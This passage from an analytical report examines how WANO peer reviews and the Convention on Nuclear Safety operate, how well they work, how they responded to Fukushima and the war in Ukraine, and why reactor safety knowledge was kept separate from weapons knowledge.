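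A company could join WANO without trusting any foreign government. No treaty created the organization, and it excluded regulators and reactor designers. It dealt only with how people run power plants, which reveals little about weapons. A British energy minister told Parliament that no department had attended the launch and that WANO was independent of government (Hansard, 1989). That independence was only partial, because a ministry ran the Soviet plants and the British state owned Marshall's company. But it was enough for governments that would have refused foreign inspectors to tolerate visits by foreign engineers.

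The founders also avoided giving any one country control. They set up regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo, with a small office in London to coordinate them. Members generally joined the nearest centre, so the operators of most Soviet-designed reactors belonged to the Moscow centre. The regional structure probably made the association easier for the Soviet side to accept, but it also meant WANO's standards could vary between regions.

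Marshall pointed out that scientists, designers, regulators and governments had worked together across borders for years, while plant operators rarely had. A Soviet station manager would not normally have expected to visit a Western plant. Marshall therefore wanted every plant in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe to take part in at least one exchange of visits by April 1991. The Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine and Duke Power in the United States had already agreed to a second exchange, this time for three months instead of two weeks.

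He also told the conference that whether an accident happened depended on the operators, not on governments, regulators or designers. This fitted the Soviet account of 1986, which the IAEA's advisers did not correct until 1992. By then WANO had left design out of its work, and it began to change this only after Fukushima.

### What the operators stood to lose

Marshall said that fear of another company's mistake held the members together. They had seen an accident in one country hurt operators in others. Washington recounts that after Chernobyl, the Netherlands dropped its plans for two new reactors, and Austria, Denmark and Ireland gave up nuclear power altogether. The Soviet government also stopped building several plants and abandoned a number of planned sites. Washington adds that operators became less resistant to outside oversight because many in the industry believed that public opposition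 would otherwise keep holding back its growth.

Fukushima later showed how quickly an accident at one plant could affect the operators of others. Ingemar Engkvist, who headed WANO until the end of 2022, was about to sign contracts to extend the lives of German reactors when the accident happened. He recalled in World Nuclear News' *In Quotes* that this "changed overnight". By August 2012, 48 Japanese reactors were out of service, most of them at plants that the tsunami had not damaged.

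Insurance linked the operators more directly, at least in the United States. Under American law, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the country's reactors have to contribute. In 1988 Congress raised the maximum contribution to $63 million per reactor. No such pool covered the whole world, so a Soviet accident could affect an American company's licences and its customers' opinion, but hardly its insurance.

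Engkvist described operators as "hostages of each other, more or less". This explains why they want everyone's plants to be safe, but not why a badly run company would spend money on its own plants. Such a company can benefit from the others' good reputation while doing little to earn it. The others need some way to pressure it to change.

### The American model

The American body that Marshall's founders copied, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), had several. Power companies founded it in Atlanta nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. Joseph Rees, an American political scientist, used the phrase about hostages as the title of his study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which examines how an industry could regulate itself when its members had an obvious motive to go easy on each other.

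Part of his answer was embarrassment. INPO teams visited every plant and graded it from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year the chief executives met in private and saw how each company had done. An executive who could ignore a critical report from engineers found it much harder to ignore a room full of peers who feared that one company's mistakes would hurt them all.

The companies also had a financial reason to seek good grades from INPO. They insured much of their property through a mutual insurer that took the grades into account when it set premiums, so a poor grade cost a company money every year, even if nothing went wrong.

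The third lever was the government regulator, the NRC. INPO had complained for years about poor management at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little result. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the operating company's directors that top management was at fault, and the chief executive soon left. Rees concluded that INPO was as effective as it was because companies knew the NRC stood behind it. The Peach Bottom case supports his conclusion and suggests that embarrassment had not been enough.

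Marshall said in 1990 that INPO had brought "dramatic improvements", and WANO adopted its method of reviewing plants. But WANO initially lacked most of INPO's means of putting pressure on operators. No insurer covered all of WANO's members, and for its first two decades it gave no grades. Its members answered to some thirty national regulators, some of which were weak or belonged to the same government as the plant. This initial weakness is relevant to any proposal to use WANO as a model for another industry, such as AI.

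### A review from start to finish

WANO began a pilot programme of voluntary reviews in 1991 and carried out the first one at Paks, in Hungary, in 1992. The programme spread slowly. *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* (Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen, 2003) reports that half of the world's nuclear plants had hosted a review by early 2000, and that WANO expected to reach the rest by 2005. WANO later required its members to host reviews.

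Alexey Kovynev, a former shift supervisor at Zaporizhzhia, joined a review team for the first time in 2013 and described the process in Nuclear Engineering International.

The plant and its regional centre agree on a date. The centre then assembles a team of up to 25 people from other companies, if possible with at least one from each region. The leader must have worked in the industry for at least ten years and reached the level of plant manager. The others need five years' experience and have usually been supervisors, shift managers or heads of department. About six months before the review, the plant sends the team its procedures, maintenance schedules, performance figures and analyses of past events.

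The team spends at least ten working days at the plant. Its members watch people at work, including control-room crews on the simulator, and compare what they see with a WANO document that Kovynev says reads like a description of an ideal nuclear station. They do not check whether the plant meets national regulations. As on an IAEA mission, the reviewers work with counterparts from the plant's staff and compare notes daily.

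The team uses these observations to draw up "areas for improvement". Each one describes a gap between the plant and the best practice in the industry, with the supporting facts, possible consequences and likely causes. If reviewers see several workers skip the same check, for example, they are supposed to ask why supervisors had not noticed. Before the team leaves, it goes through the facts with the plant's managers so that nobody can dispute them later. It then presents the main problems in person to the company's chief executive, who controls the money to fix them.

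Only the company and WANO's regional centres receive the report. Regional centre staff who were not on the review team check the report's quality and look for problems that other plants share. The centre can send specialists to help. About two years later a smaller team, often including some of the same people, returns to see whether the repairs and changes have worked.

WANO reviews new reactors before their first chain reaction, when problems are still cheap to fix. It carried out the first of these reviews at two Ukrainian plants, Khmelnytskyi and Rivne.

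### What confidentiality buys and costs

Marshall called confidentiality WANO's "golden rule". The rule covers the reviews and the reports that members must send each other after an incident. He reasoned that people will not describe their own mistakes frankly if their account may end up in a newspaper. Engkvist added that plants want to discuss their weaknesses without interference from regulators.

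The comparison with the IAEA gives this some support. Wahlström and colleagues observed that the agency's reports often become public in some form, which tends to make them "quite diplomatic". They thought WANO's secrecy allowed franker reviews that taught plants more, although many plant staff still saw a review as one more burden. The three researchers relied partly on discussions with WANO's staff, and none of the reviews were public, so they could not test how frank the reports were.

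Secrecy also removes the pressure of publicity on plants. People who live near a reactor and neighbouring countries cannot find out whether its owner ignored WANO's advice. The public has to take the association's word that the reviews are strict. Wahlström and colleagues doubted that WANO could fix this by publishing more, because plants might start to compete for good reports and stop volunteering bad news.

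Some managers hide mistakes even from their own company. In February 2012 a maintenance error cut off the outside power supply to the Kori 1 reactor in South Korea. One emergency generator failed to start and the other was out of service, so the plant had no mains power for 12 minutes and no cooling for 19. The reactor was already shut down for refuelling and nobody was hurt, but the station manager concealed the event from the regulator and from the company's head office. George Felgate, then WANO's managing director, cited the case in a lecture that year, *Post-Fukushima WANO* (Felgate 2012). The commission that had recommended faster event reporting a few months earlier included an executive of the same Korean company. A promise of confidentiality does much less to reassure a manager who fears head office than one who fears the press.

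### Fukushima and the reforms

WANO set up a commission of 14 senior executives in April 2011, a month after the Fukushima accident. Its members included Vladimir Asmolov of Rosenergoatom, which runs Russia's nuclear plants, and Yuriy Nedashkovsky of its Ukrainian counterpart, Energoatom. WANO's members unanimously approved the commission's recommendations at a meeting in Shenzhen, China, that October.

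The association maintained that the accident "was not a failure of WANO", as World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO* reported. But it admitted gaps in its work on emergency planning, severe accidents, spent fuel storage and, to some extent, design. Felgate was less sure, and asked the young professionals at his lecture, "Did WANO fail?"

There is a good case that the Fukushima accident was a failure for WANO. Felgate's slides listed earlier events in which natural hazards had overwhelmed a plant's defences, including a flood at Blayais in France in 1999 and the tsunami that hit the Madras plant in India in 2004. WANO's first promise had been to spread such lessons, yet Fukushima Daiichi still lost its emergency power to a tsunami. WANO could answer that sea walls and the position of generators are matters of design, which lay outside its remit, but its own members had set that remit.

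| | Before Fukushima | After the reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of reviews | About every six years | Every four years, with a return visit after two |
| Scope | Operation and the prevention of accidents | Also emergency planning, severe accidents, spent fuel and some aspects of design |
| Company headquarters | No required review | A review every six years |
| Grading | None | A confidential numerical rating for each plant |
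| London office | Coordination | Stronger role under a chief executive, with internal reviews of every WANO office |

WANO most resembles INPO in its rating of plants. According to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018), the rating compares a plant's overall safety with that of the rest of the world's industry, and is meant to give chief executives a figure they can act on. It has less force than the American grades had, because no worldwide insurer charges more for a low rating.

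WANO expanded its reviews only modestly to cover design. Reviewers now look at whether a plant properly manages the features its safety depends on, but WANO still does not evaluate the design itself or recommend changes to it. A team could therefore check whether a plant maintains and tests its flood barriers, but the owner and the regulator remain responsible for judging whether the barriers are high enough.

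More frequent reviews needed many more people. According to WANO's *Paris Centre* page, the centre's staff grew from 40 in 2010 to 157 in December 2025. Even so, WANO came to think that visits every two years were too infrequent to tell whether a plant's plans were working. Since 2019 its members have been moving to closer monitoring, with feedback roughly every quarter. In World Nuclear News' *WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows*, the outgoing chairman, Tom Mitchell, expected the new system to be complete by the end of that year. WANO was also preparing a fifth regional centre, in Shanghai.

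### Has it made reactors safer?

Plants run more smoothly than they did in 1980. Operators count unplanned automatic shutdowns, which usually happen because equipment has failed or someone has made a mistake. The typical American reactor had about seven a year in 1980 and fewer than two by 1990, the decade in which INPO was building up its reviews. Worldwide, the rate fell by more than half between 1990 and the mid-2000s.

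It is much harder to say how much of this WANO caused. During the same years, regulators tightened their rules, owners replaced old equipment, and Western governments paid for repairs to Soviet-designed reactors. Competition in electricity markets also gave American owners a strong reason to keep their plants running, since a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. And because every operator belongs to WANO, there are no non-members to compare them with.

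Because the reviews spread slowly, researchers could compare plants that hosted one in the mid-1990s with those that waited until after 2000, and see whether the first group improved sooner. But the early hosts were volunteers and may have been better run to begin with, and the findings that would help to separate the effect of the reviews from that of better management are secret. WANO's own evidence consists largely of stories. *Peer review a potent catalyst for change*, for example, describes a Kansai Electric plant in Japan whose managers spent more time watching work in the field after a review. The story is plausible, but WANO chose it and also judged that the plant had improved.

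Unplanned shutdowns are also a poor guide to the risk of the most serious accidents. A plant can go for years without an unplanned shutdown and still have a sea wall that is too low, so a falling shutdown rate does not show that reviews prevent disasters. At Paks, the first plant WANO reviewed, 30 fuel assemblies overheated and broke apart in a cleaning tank in 2003, eleven years after the review. That single accident does not show that the review was useless.

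WANO probably deserves some credit for the improvement in everyday operation, particularly in Eastern Europe, where plants had been the most isolated. Felgate counted 23 events that damaged a reactor core and attributed 16 of them to human error, which WANO's reviewers look for. Nobody has shown that WANO has had an effect on severe accidents with other causes.

### Russian members since 2022

Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia plant in early March 2022. Petro Kotin, the head of Energoatom, asked WANO's leaders to help stop what he called Russian nuclear terrorism, according to Ukrinform's *Energoatom asks world nuclear community to stop Russia’s nuclear terrorism*. Energoatom had belonged to WANO's Moscow Centre since 1989. On 31 March, WANO's board let it move to the Paris Centre with all 15 of its reactors, as reported in Interfax's *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers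 all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center* (2022).

The closed Chernobyl plant followed in July. Its management explained in *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre* (2022) that Russian forces had occupied the site and that the Moscow Centre had never condemned the occupation. The plant stayed in WANO because it valued the exchange of experience. The Czech and Hungarian operators, whose plants had also been in the Moscow Centre's area, are now listed as members of the Paris Centre, though WANO does not say when they joined it.

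WANO did not expel its Russian members or take sides. In October 2022 its board resolved to preserve the association's unity in supporting Zaporizhzhia and to keep any station from becoming isolated from the industry. The passages quoted in World Nuclear News' *WANO resolution stresses unity in supporting Zaporizhzhia* call on "all parties" to help and do not name Russia. Engkvist said WANO would normally have sent a review team at once, but could not do so until its people would be safe there. He kept in regular contact with both the Ukrainian and Russian operators, and left negotiations with governments to the IAEA.

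The Russian side has remained active in WANO. The Moscow Centre met in Armenia in April 2023 to discuss its peer reviews, with staff from London present, according to Armenian NPP's *WANO MC General Meeting and Governing Board Meeting in Armenia* (2023). The Russian state agency TASS reported that the head of Rosenergoatom attended WANO's general meeting in Abu Dhabi in 2024.

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, by contrast, suspended Russia in 2022. *In Nuclear Organisations, Russia Continues to Wield Outsized Influence*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, argues for keeping Russia in bodies that deal with safety, because accidents can cross borders, but reviewing its leading positions in them. It also argues that Moscow uses a forum for regulators to make its reactors more attractive to foreign buyers. It does not discuss WANO, whose reviews are secret and so would be of little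 use for promoting reactors.

WANO has stayed neutral, and a Ukrainian engineer could reasonably see its silence about the seizure of the Zaporizhzhia plant as a failure to defend the people who run it. Its neutrality has also done little to make the plant safer, because the danger there comes from an army and not from bad habits in the control room. But Ukrainian operators, who had more reason than anyone to leave WANO, moved to another of its regional centres instead. The regional structure WANO adopted in 1989 let them leave the Moscow centre without losing touch with the rest of the industry.

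## The Convention on Nuclear Safety

In the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, governments accepted a legal duty to keep their own nuclear power plants safe. WANO, by contrast, reviews companies, and most countries have no legal duty to follow the IAEA's standards. The treaty gives nobody the power to inspect a plant or punish a government that neglects its duties. Instead, countries meet about every three years to report on their plants and answer each other's questions.

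### Why it took until 1994

People had suggested a treaty on reactor safety since the 1960s, but in 1986 the countries with the largest nuclear programmes still refused binding rules. The collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe probably did most to change this. Western governments could now look closely at the Soviet-built reactors there, and many were alarmed. Germany closed the reactors at Greifswald, in the former East, in 1990, but it could not close those in Bulgaria or Ukraine.

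Odette Jankowitsch-Prevor, secretary to the group that drafted the treaty, describes the negotiations in the joint volume of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In 1990 the members of the European Community proposed that the IAEA hold a conference on reactor safety. The conference met in Vienna in September 1991, and the German environment minister, Klaus Töpfer, proposed a convention there. The delegates agreed that the world needed an "integrated international approach", but said that governments should enforce safety mainly at home. About 100 experts from 45 countries then drafted the text in seven meetings over two years.

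The hardest question was what the treaty should cover. One group, mostly European countries with few or no nuclear plants, wanted it to cover the whole civil fuel cycle, along with research reactors and radioactive waste. They favoured a general agreement with detailed standards in annexes, and some wanted compulsory IAEA safety controls. Officials from countries with large nuclear programmes wanted a single text of broad principles that applied only to power plants.

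The countries with large programmes got nearly everything they asked for. The treaty covers any "land-based civil nuclear power plant", including the fuel and waste stores on its site. The other camp got a promise in the preamble to start work on waste, which led to a separate treaty in 1997. This outcome was likely because a reactor treaty without the reactor owners would have been pointless. The drafters required 22 ratifications for the convention to take effect, including 17 from countries with reactors, at a time when only 32 countries had working nuclear power plants. It came into force in October 1996.

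According to Jankowitsch-Prevor, even the camp that wanted a broad treaty asked for it to cover only civil facilities. The word "civil" excluded military plutonium reactors, some of which were still running in Russia, and "land-based" excluded submarines. The 1986 notification convention, however, covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located". Governments were evidently more willing to warn each other about an accident at a military reactor than to share details of its design and staffing every three years.

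Weapons also affected the negotiations because, even after the Cold War, Western governments did not treat help with reactor safety as entirely separate from the spread of weapons. China and most developing countries wanted technical help with reactor safety to be a central part of the treaty. The major Western countries did not want a duty to provide it, and they also worried that such a duty could let countries get nuclear help without binding themselves to non-proliferation. The final text mentions technical cooperation "where appropriate" but obliges no country to provide it.

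As reactor designs change, the definition no longer clearly covers all of them. Read literally, it excludes the Akademik Lomonosov, a floating Russian plant that has supplied an Arctic port since 2019. *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), an account by France's nuclear safety authority, ASNR, reports that France, Japan and Canada proposed a thorough discussion of which reactor types the treaty should cover. The parties agreed only to consider how to hold that discussion.

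### What governments promised

The drafters took most of the technical content from an IAEA document on the fundamentals of safety, which regulators already broadly accepted. The table gives the main duties in the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994).

| Subject | What the government must do | What it can decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Give it adequate powers, money and staff, and separate it effectively from bodies that promote nuclear power | How much separation is enough |
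| Operator | Ensure that the licence holder has prime responsibility for safety | How to hold it to that |
| Siting | Assess the hazards of the site and consult neighbours the plant could affect | Whether to build despite a neighbour's objections |
| Design | Ensure several reliable levels of protection and proven technology | How many levels, and of what kind |
| Radiation | Keep doses as low as reasonably achievable and within national limits | The limits |
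| Emergencies | Test plans on and off the site, and inform neighbours | How often to test |
| Existing plants | Make all reasonably practicable improvements, or plan to shut the plant down | When to shut it down |

The treaty mostly requires governments to "take the appropriate steps" towards these ends. They have to make a proper effort, so an accident would not in itself prove that a government had broken the treaty.

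The convention requires "effective separation" between a country's nuclear regulator and the bodies that promote nuclear power, but Japan's case shows how loosely this can be interpreted. Japan joined the convention in the 1990s but kept its regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power until after the Fukushima accident. Yet the three IAEA lawyers in the joint volume report that the parties at the April 2005 review meeting, including Japan, concluded that everyone present was complying with the treaty. Either two offices in the same ministry can count as "effective separation", or the other governments preferred not to raise the issue.

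The article on existing plants applies to all parties to the convention, but Jankowitsch-Prevor says it was clearly directed at the reactors of Central Europe and the former Soviet Union. It is the only part of the treaty that can require a government to close a plant, though the government can consider its energy supply and the social and economic effects when choosing a date. Ukraine ran the last reactor at Chernobyl until December 2000 and closed it under an agreement with the G7 that included financial help. Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia closed eight Soviet-designed reactors between 2002 and 2009 because the European Union made this a condition of membership. The convention may have helped by establishing that old reactors had to be upgraded or closed, but the money and the offer of membership probably mattered far more.

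### An "incentive convention"

The preamble calls the treaty an "incentive Convention". The term had no settled meaning in international law, and the drafters apparently invented it. Jankowitsch-Prevor explains that by "incentive" they meant something closer to encouragement, or the wish to keep up with others, and not a material reward.

The convention's drafters needed a way to check whether governments kept their promises, but the countries with reactors insisted that safety remained a national responsibility. They therefore relied on self-interest. No government wants an accident, so the drafters expected pressure from other countries with reactors to work better than any outside control they could write into law.

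If two governments disagree about what the safety convention requires, they can only discuss it at a meeting of the parties. The notification convention, by contrast, offers an optional route to a court. A government can leave the safety convention on a year's notice without giving a reason. It can also withhold information about national security or the guarding of its plants, and the debates on national reports are confidential.

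A government's interest in avoiding accidents does not guarantee that it will fix known flaws. The Soviet government had strong reasons to avoid the Chernobyl accident, yet nobody had fixed the known flaw in the control rods. A review is therefore probably most useful when it tells a government about a problem it has missed, and much less useful when officials already know about the problem and have decided to live with it.

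Washington, writing two years before the first review meeting, thought this kind of friendly review could work if it came with peer pressure and public scrutiny. The treaty creates some peer pressure. Public scrutiny is harder because outsiders can read the reports governments publish but not other governments' comments on them.

### France's review in 2025 and 2026

France's latest review is a good example of the process because France has more than fifty power reactors and publishes its reports. ASNR's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) states that ASNR coordinated the national report, with contributions from others, and submitted it on 28 August 2025, four days before the deadline. The report covers France's duties under the treaty and the main developments and challenges of the next three years. In the United States, the NRC writes the report with INPO, the industry's own review body,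 according to the title page of the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026).

Governments then had until 15 December to send each other written questions and until 16 March to answer them. ASNR staff, mostly from its regional offices, read the foreign reports and sent questions or comments to more than 80 countries. France received over 240 questions, and ASNR's departments and the French operators prepared the answers.

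The review meeting opened in Vienna on 13 April 2026. For the first week the parties split into seven country groups, which met at the same time. Each group included countries with large and small nuclear programmes and some with none, so a country without reactors could question one with dozens. Delegates could also sit in on other groups.

France presented its report on 17 April. ASNR's deputy director general described how France regulates its reactors and what had changed, and an executive from EDF, the state-owned operator, gave the company's view. The other delegates asked about upgrades to older reactors, a recent reform of French nuclear oversight and the supply of skilled staff.

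Each group has a rapporteur, who drafts a short report on every country the group reviews. The whole group, including the country under review, must agree on the text. There are four kinds of findings. A "good practice" is something others could copy, and an "area of good performance" is lesser praise. A "challenge" is a difficult problem the country must deal with, and a "suggestion" is a way to improve.

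France was credited with nine areas of good performance and one good practice, the industry's plan to recruit and train enough people. ASNR also lists two "key issues". It will have to review several applications for new reactors at once, and it must take a position on whether existing reactors can run for more than 60 years. Both are serious, but they concern ASNR's decisions and workload more than any defect at a plant, and ASNR almost certainly expected them. The 240 written questions may well have been more searching than the final list.

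In the second week all the parties met to agree on a summary, which requires everyone's consent. It describes problems that many countries share, such as an ageing workforce, extreme weather and unreliable suppliers, but readers cannot tell from it which country has the worst-run reactors.

### The Swiss proposal of 2014

After Fukushima, Switzerland tried to make the treaty stricter. At the review meeting in spring 2014, it proposed an amendment to the article on design. New plants would have to be designed to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that contaminate land outside the plant for a long time. Governments would also have to apply these objectives to existing plants when deciding what to improve.

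Most of the disagreement was over the second part. Engineers can design a new reactor to meet such a goal, but adding the same protection to one from the 1970s can be very expensive or practically impossible. The United States, most of whose reactors were old, opposed the amendment, as did Russia. American officials argued that ratification would take many years and leave some countries bound by the new rule and others by the old one. This was a reasonable objection, since every amendment needs ratification, but the cost of upgrading old plants probably mattered at least as much.

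Most European governments supported the Swiss. Enough parties voted to send the proposal to a diplomatic conference, which met in Vienna on 9 February 2015. By then it was clear that the amendment would not get consensus. The conference instead unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which has no legal force.

The declaration keeps the Swiss objective for new plants, with slightly softer wording. For existing plants, it calls for regular safety assessments to identify improvements that would bring them closer to that objective, and for governments to make the "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements in good time. It also calls for national rules to take the IAEA's standards into account.

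Much of this was already in the treaty. In 1994, governments had promised to assess their existing plants throughout their lives and to make reasonably practicable improvements where necessary. The declaration made the purpose of those improvements clearer, so an engineer can now ask whether a particular filter or backup pump would help to prevent long-term contamination. But a government that decides the pump costs too much has broken no law. The European Union had put a similar objective into binding law for its members in July 2014, so the idea was workable, at least among countries that already shared a court.

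The parties have since made the declaration part of their reviews. According to their *Summary Report* (2023), every party with operating plants except one confirmed in its national report that it had followed the principles, and the remaining party explained in its presentation how it met them. Nobody outside the process checked these statements. With so many old reactors still running, these uniform claims of compliance suggest that governments interpret "reasonably practicable" loosely.

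### Does it make reactors safer?

Almost every country with nuclear power has joined the convention. The main exception is Iran, which has run a power reactor at Bushehr since 2011 and was not among the 98 parties in April 2026. The table compares the last two review meetings, using the 2023 summary and the contracting parties' *Summary Report* (2026).

| | March 2023 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
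| Parties to the convention | 91 | 98 |
| Parties that attended | 81 | 87 |
| Parties that filed no report | 8 | 13 |
| Written questions | 5,112 | 5,481 |
| Parties that asked no written questions | 30 | 33 |
| Good practices and areas of good performance | 256 | 229 |
| Challenges and suggestions | 262 | 221 |

Thirteen parties filed no report in 2026. None of them has a nuclear power plant, and many have few staff to spare for a two-week meeting in Vienna, so the missing reports are less serious than they look. But reporting is the one duty in the treaty that anyone can easily check, and these parties faced no consequences for breaching it.

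Bangladesh is a more worrying case. It is building its first nuclear power plant, so it probably has more to gain from foreign advice than most. In 2023 it did not attend the sessions of its own country group. In 2026 it presented its report but was one of only three parties that did not answer the written questions they received. The other two, Lebanon and Tunisia, have no nuclear plants.

Critics can fairly say that the review process is too polite. VATESI, Lithuania's regulator, reported in *Lithuania's success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* that all parties at the meeting agreed that the country was properly fulfilling its obligations. This was a weak test of the process, because Lithuania closed its last reactor in 2009. In 2023 the parties complained that some answers to written questions lacked technical substance. At two meetings, including the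 one in 2023, they found that different groups had used different standards for praise and criticism, even though they had introduced checklists between the meetings to prevent this.

In both years, though, the groups recorded about as many challenges and suggestions as good practices and areas of good performance, so the reviews included criticism as well as praise. It is harder to know how many of the challenges the countries concerned already knew about. A regulator may even welcome a challenge, because it can cite the finding when asking its government for more staff.

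The three IAEA lawyers wrote in 2006 that early pessimism about the reviews had "clearly been proven ill-founded". They pointed out that about three times as many delegates attended the second meeting, in 2002, as the first, in 1999, and that many governments had begun to publish their reports and answers. These are signs of interest and openness, and the lawyers worked for the agency that organizes the meetings. Openness has also stalled somewhat. Only twelve national reports were on the IAEA's website at the time of each of the last two meetings, although the agency posts the rest 90 days later unless a government objects.

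The best evidence of change comes from the related treaty on radioactive waste, which uses the same kind of review. At its first meeting, the parties concluded that several countries had, in the months beforehand, improved how they managed spent fuel or waste because they knew they would have to report on it. The same has probably happened with reactors, since a regulator that has to explain every three years how it meets each article will sometimes find one that it doesn't meet. But it is very hard to name a reactor that a government repaired or closed because of a review under the safety convention, partly because the debates are confidential.

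### The war in Ukraine at the 2023 and 2026 meetings

The pandemic forced the parties to cancel the meeting planned for 2020, and they combined it with the next one in March 2023. By then Russian troops had held the Zaporizhzhia plant for a year. The 2023 summary says that one party could only partially meet its commitments because of "the ongoing armed conflict in the country". It mentions the situation in Ukraine several times but does not identify Russia as the invader.

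Euratom, the EU's nuclear community, and forty governments, including the United States, objected to the summary in a separate *Joint Like-Minded Statement at the Joint Eighth and Ninth Review Meeting* (2023), published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. They said that every country group had discussed the dangers of the invasion and that the summary did not reflect this accurately. They had nevertheless let it pass, because Russia would never have consented to a text that named it as the invader. The Czech nuclear regulator, SÚJB, whose head had chaired the meeting, called the unanimous adoption a "great success" in *Nuclear Safety Convention Review Meeting 2023 was successfully concluded* (2023).

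The dispute was sharper in April 2026, because Russia's national report claimed that the Zaporizhzhia plant had come under Russian jurisdiction. In its *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026), the British government replied that only Ukraine could report on the plant and asked the meeting to reject Russia's attempt to do so. The whole review depends on one government being answerable for each reactor, but both Russia and Ukraine claimed the plant's six reactors.

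Euratom and 26 EU countries also condemned the claim. Their statement, EEAS's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), listed ten articles of the treaty that they said Russia was preventing Ukraine from fulfilling, including those on the regulator's independence and the testing of emergency plans. Eleven other countries supported the statement. The United States and Hungary, which had both signed the 2023 statement, did not join this one.

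The parties again agreed on a summary, after what ASNR described as lively discussions reflecting "opposing positions among States". It says one party had lost control of a nuclear installation as a result of armed conflict. A footnote adds that some parties disagreed about the reporting on Zaporizhzhia and refers readers to the president's separate report. The summary does not say which country took the plant or reject the Russian report, although Britain had asked for the report to be rejected. The EU countries still welcomed the summary's mention of the situation.

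The technical work continued despite the dispute. Ukraine sent other countries 276 questions about their reactors, more than France received. In the second week, Russia, South Korea and China gave the three presentations at a session on strengthening national regulators, while Ukraine's regulator still had no access to Zaporizhzhia.

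## The line between reactors and weapons, and where it failed

Rivals could discuss reactor safety because little of that knowledge helps a country build a bomb. This separation was partly a lucky fact of physics, but governments also maintained it by handling reactors and weapons in separate treaties and offices. It protected weapons secrets well but did nothing to protect reactors from attack. Since 2022, Russian forces have seized Europe's largest nuclear power plant, and missiles and drones have landed on or near others.

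### Knowledge that is no use for a bomb

A country that wants a nuclear weapon has to obtain highly enriched uranium or plutonium, then make enough of it fission before the explosion blows it apart. Most of what engineers learned from Chernobyl doesn't help with either task. A containment building holds in steam and radioactive material when something breaks. Emergency cooling removes the heat that fuel keeps giving off after the chain reaction stops, but a bomb explodes long before anything could cool it. Advice on running a control room doesn't help a weapons designer either.

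| Knowledge | Use in nuclear power | Help with a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Containment design | Holds in radioactive material | None |
| Emergency cooling | Removes heat after shutdown | Almost none |
| Operator training and incident reports | Prevent mistakes and spread lessons | Almost none |
| Core physics | Predicts how the chain reaction will behave | Some, mainly for making plutonium |
| Uranium enrichment | Supplies fuel | Direct |
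| Reprocessing of spent fuel | Recovers uranium and plutonium | Direct |

Almost none of the knowledge that makes reactors safer helps a country build weapons, but there are exceptions. A country that makes plutonium for bombs also needs a reactor that doesn't break down. The physics of a core meltdown in a fast breeder reactor is a more awkward exception. If the core melts, it can collapse into a shape that reacts faster. In 1956 Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists on the American bomb project, and the British physicist J. H. Tait estimated how violent the result could be, and their calculation had a good deal in common with estimating the yield of a very inefficient bomb. Ordinary water-cooled reactors, which make up most of the world's fleet, rarely raise this problem.

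Even the news that an enrichment method works can be dangerous. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* discusses GE Hitachi's proposal to enrich uranium with lasers. Critics wondered whether the company could keep the classified details secret for decades, and whether a profitable plant would by itself inspire other countries to try the method. A better containment building raises no such worry, since everyone gains if other countries copy it.

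### Separate treaties, departments and experts

Governments also put the two subjects in different treaties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty covers the diversion of material to weapons, the 1986 and 1994 conventions cover accidents, and arms control treaties cover arsenals. The safety conventions do not depend on progress in the other treaties. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons. A month later both countries attended the review meeting of the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

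Within the IAEA, one department handles safety and nuclear security, and another handles safeguards. The Department of Safeguards is large. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025 and had almost 1,400 surveillance cameras running. Safeguards inspectors work under legal agreements, and their findings can reach the UN Security Council. A plant manager is more likely to be frank about a badly maintained pump with a visiting safety team, because that team has no part in deciding whether the country is breaking those agreements.

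Reactor and weapons experts were also mostly different people, at least in the West. Few of the engineers who ran American power stations had ever worked on warheads. Many came from the navy, and the first president of INPO, the American operators' body, had commanded the first nuclear submarine, but running a submarine's reactor doesn't teach someone how to build a bomb. The separation was much weaker in the Soviet Union, where the weapons ministry had also been responsible for the RBMK. Having separate experts may therefore have helped cooperation without being essential to it.

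Trade in reactors and fuel required more safeguards than the exchange of safety advice. The New Paradigms Forum's *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy* explains that American law requires countries that sign a nuclear cooperation agreement to accept IAEA safeguards and protect nuclear material from theft. They also need American consent before they enrich, reprocess or pass on material supplied under the agreement. Regulators could usually exchange safety advice without such an agreement.

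Physical protection, meaning the fences, guards and alarms around nuclear material, was harder to share. A 1980 international convention set standards mainly for material in international transport. A 2005 amendment extended it to material and plants inside each country, but states that responsibility for protection "rests entirely with that State". Governments had a good reason to keep protection under national control, because a report on a gap in the guards' patrols is most useful to a thief, while a report on a faulty valve helps other plant owners and is of little use to a thief.

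Relations between the United States and China suggest that cooperation on nuclear security is more fragile than cooperation on safety. The two governments opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing about ten years ago. According to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, strategic competition has since "derailed official engagement". In July 2026 experts from the two countries met at the centre for an unofficial dialogue instead. Safety work has held up better, as the joint review of Shin Kori 2 showed that year.

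### Helping a rival lock up its weapons

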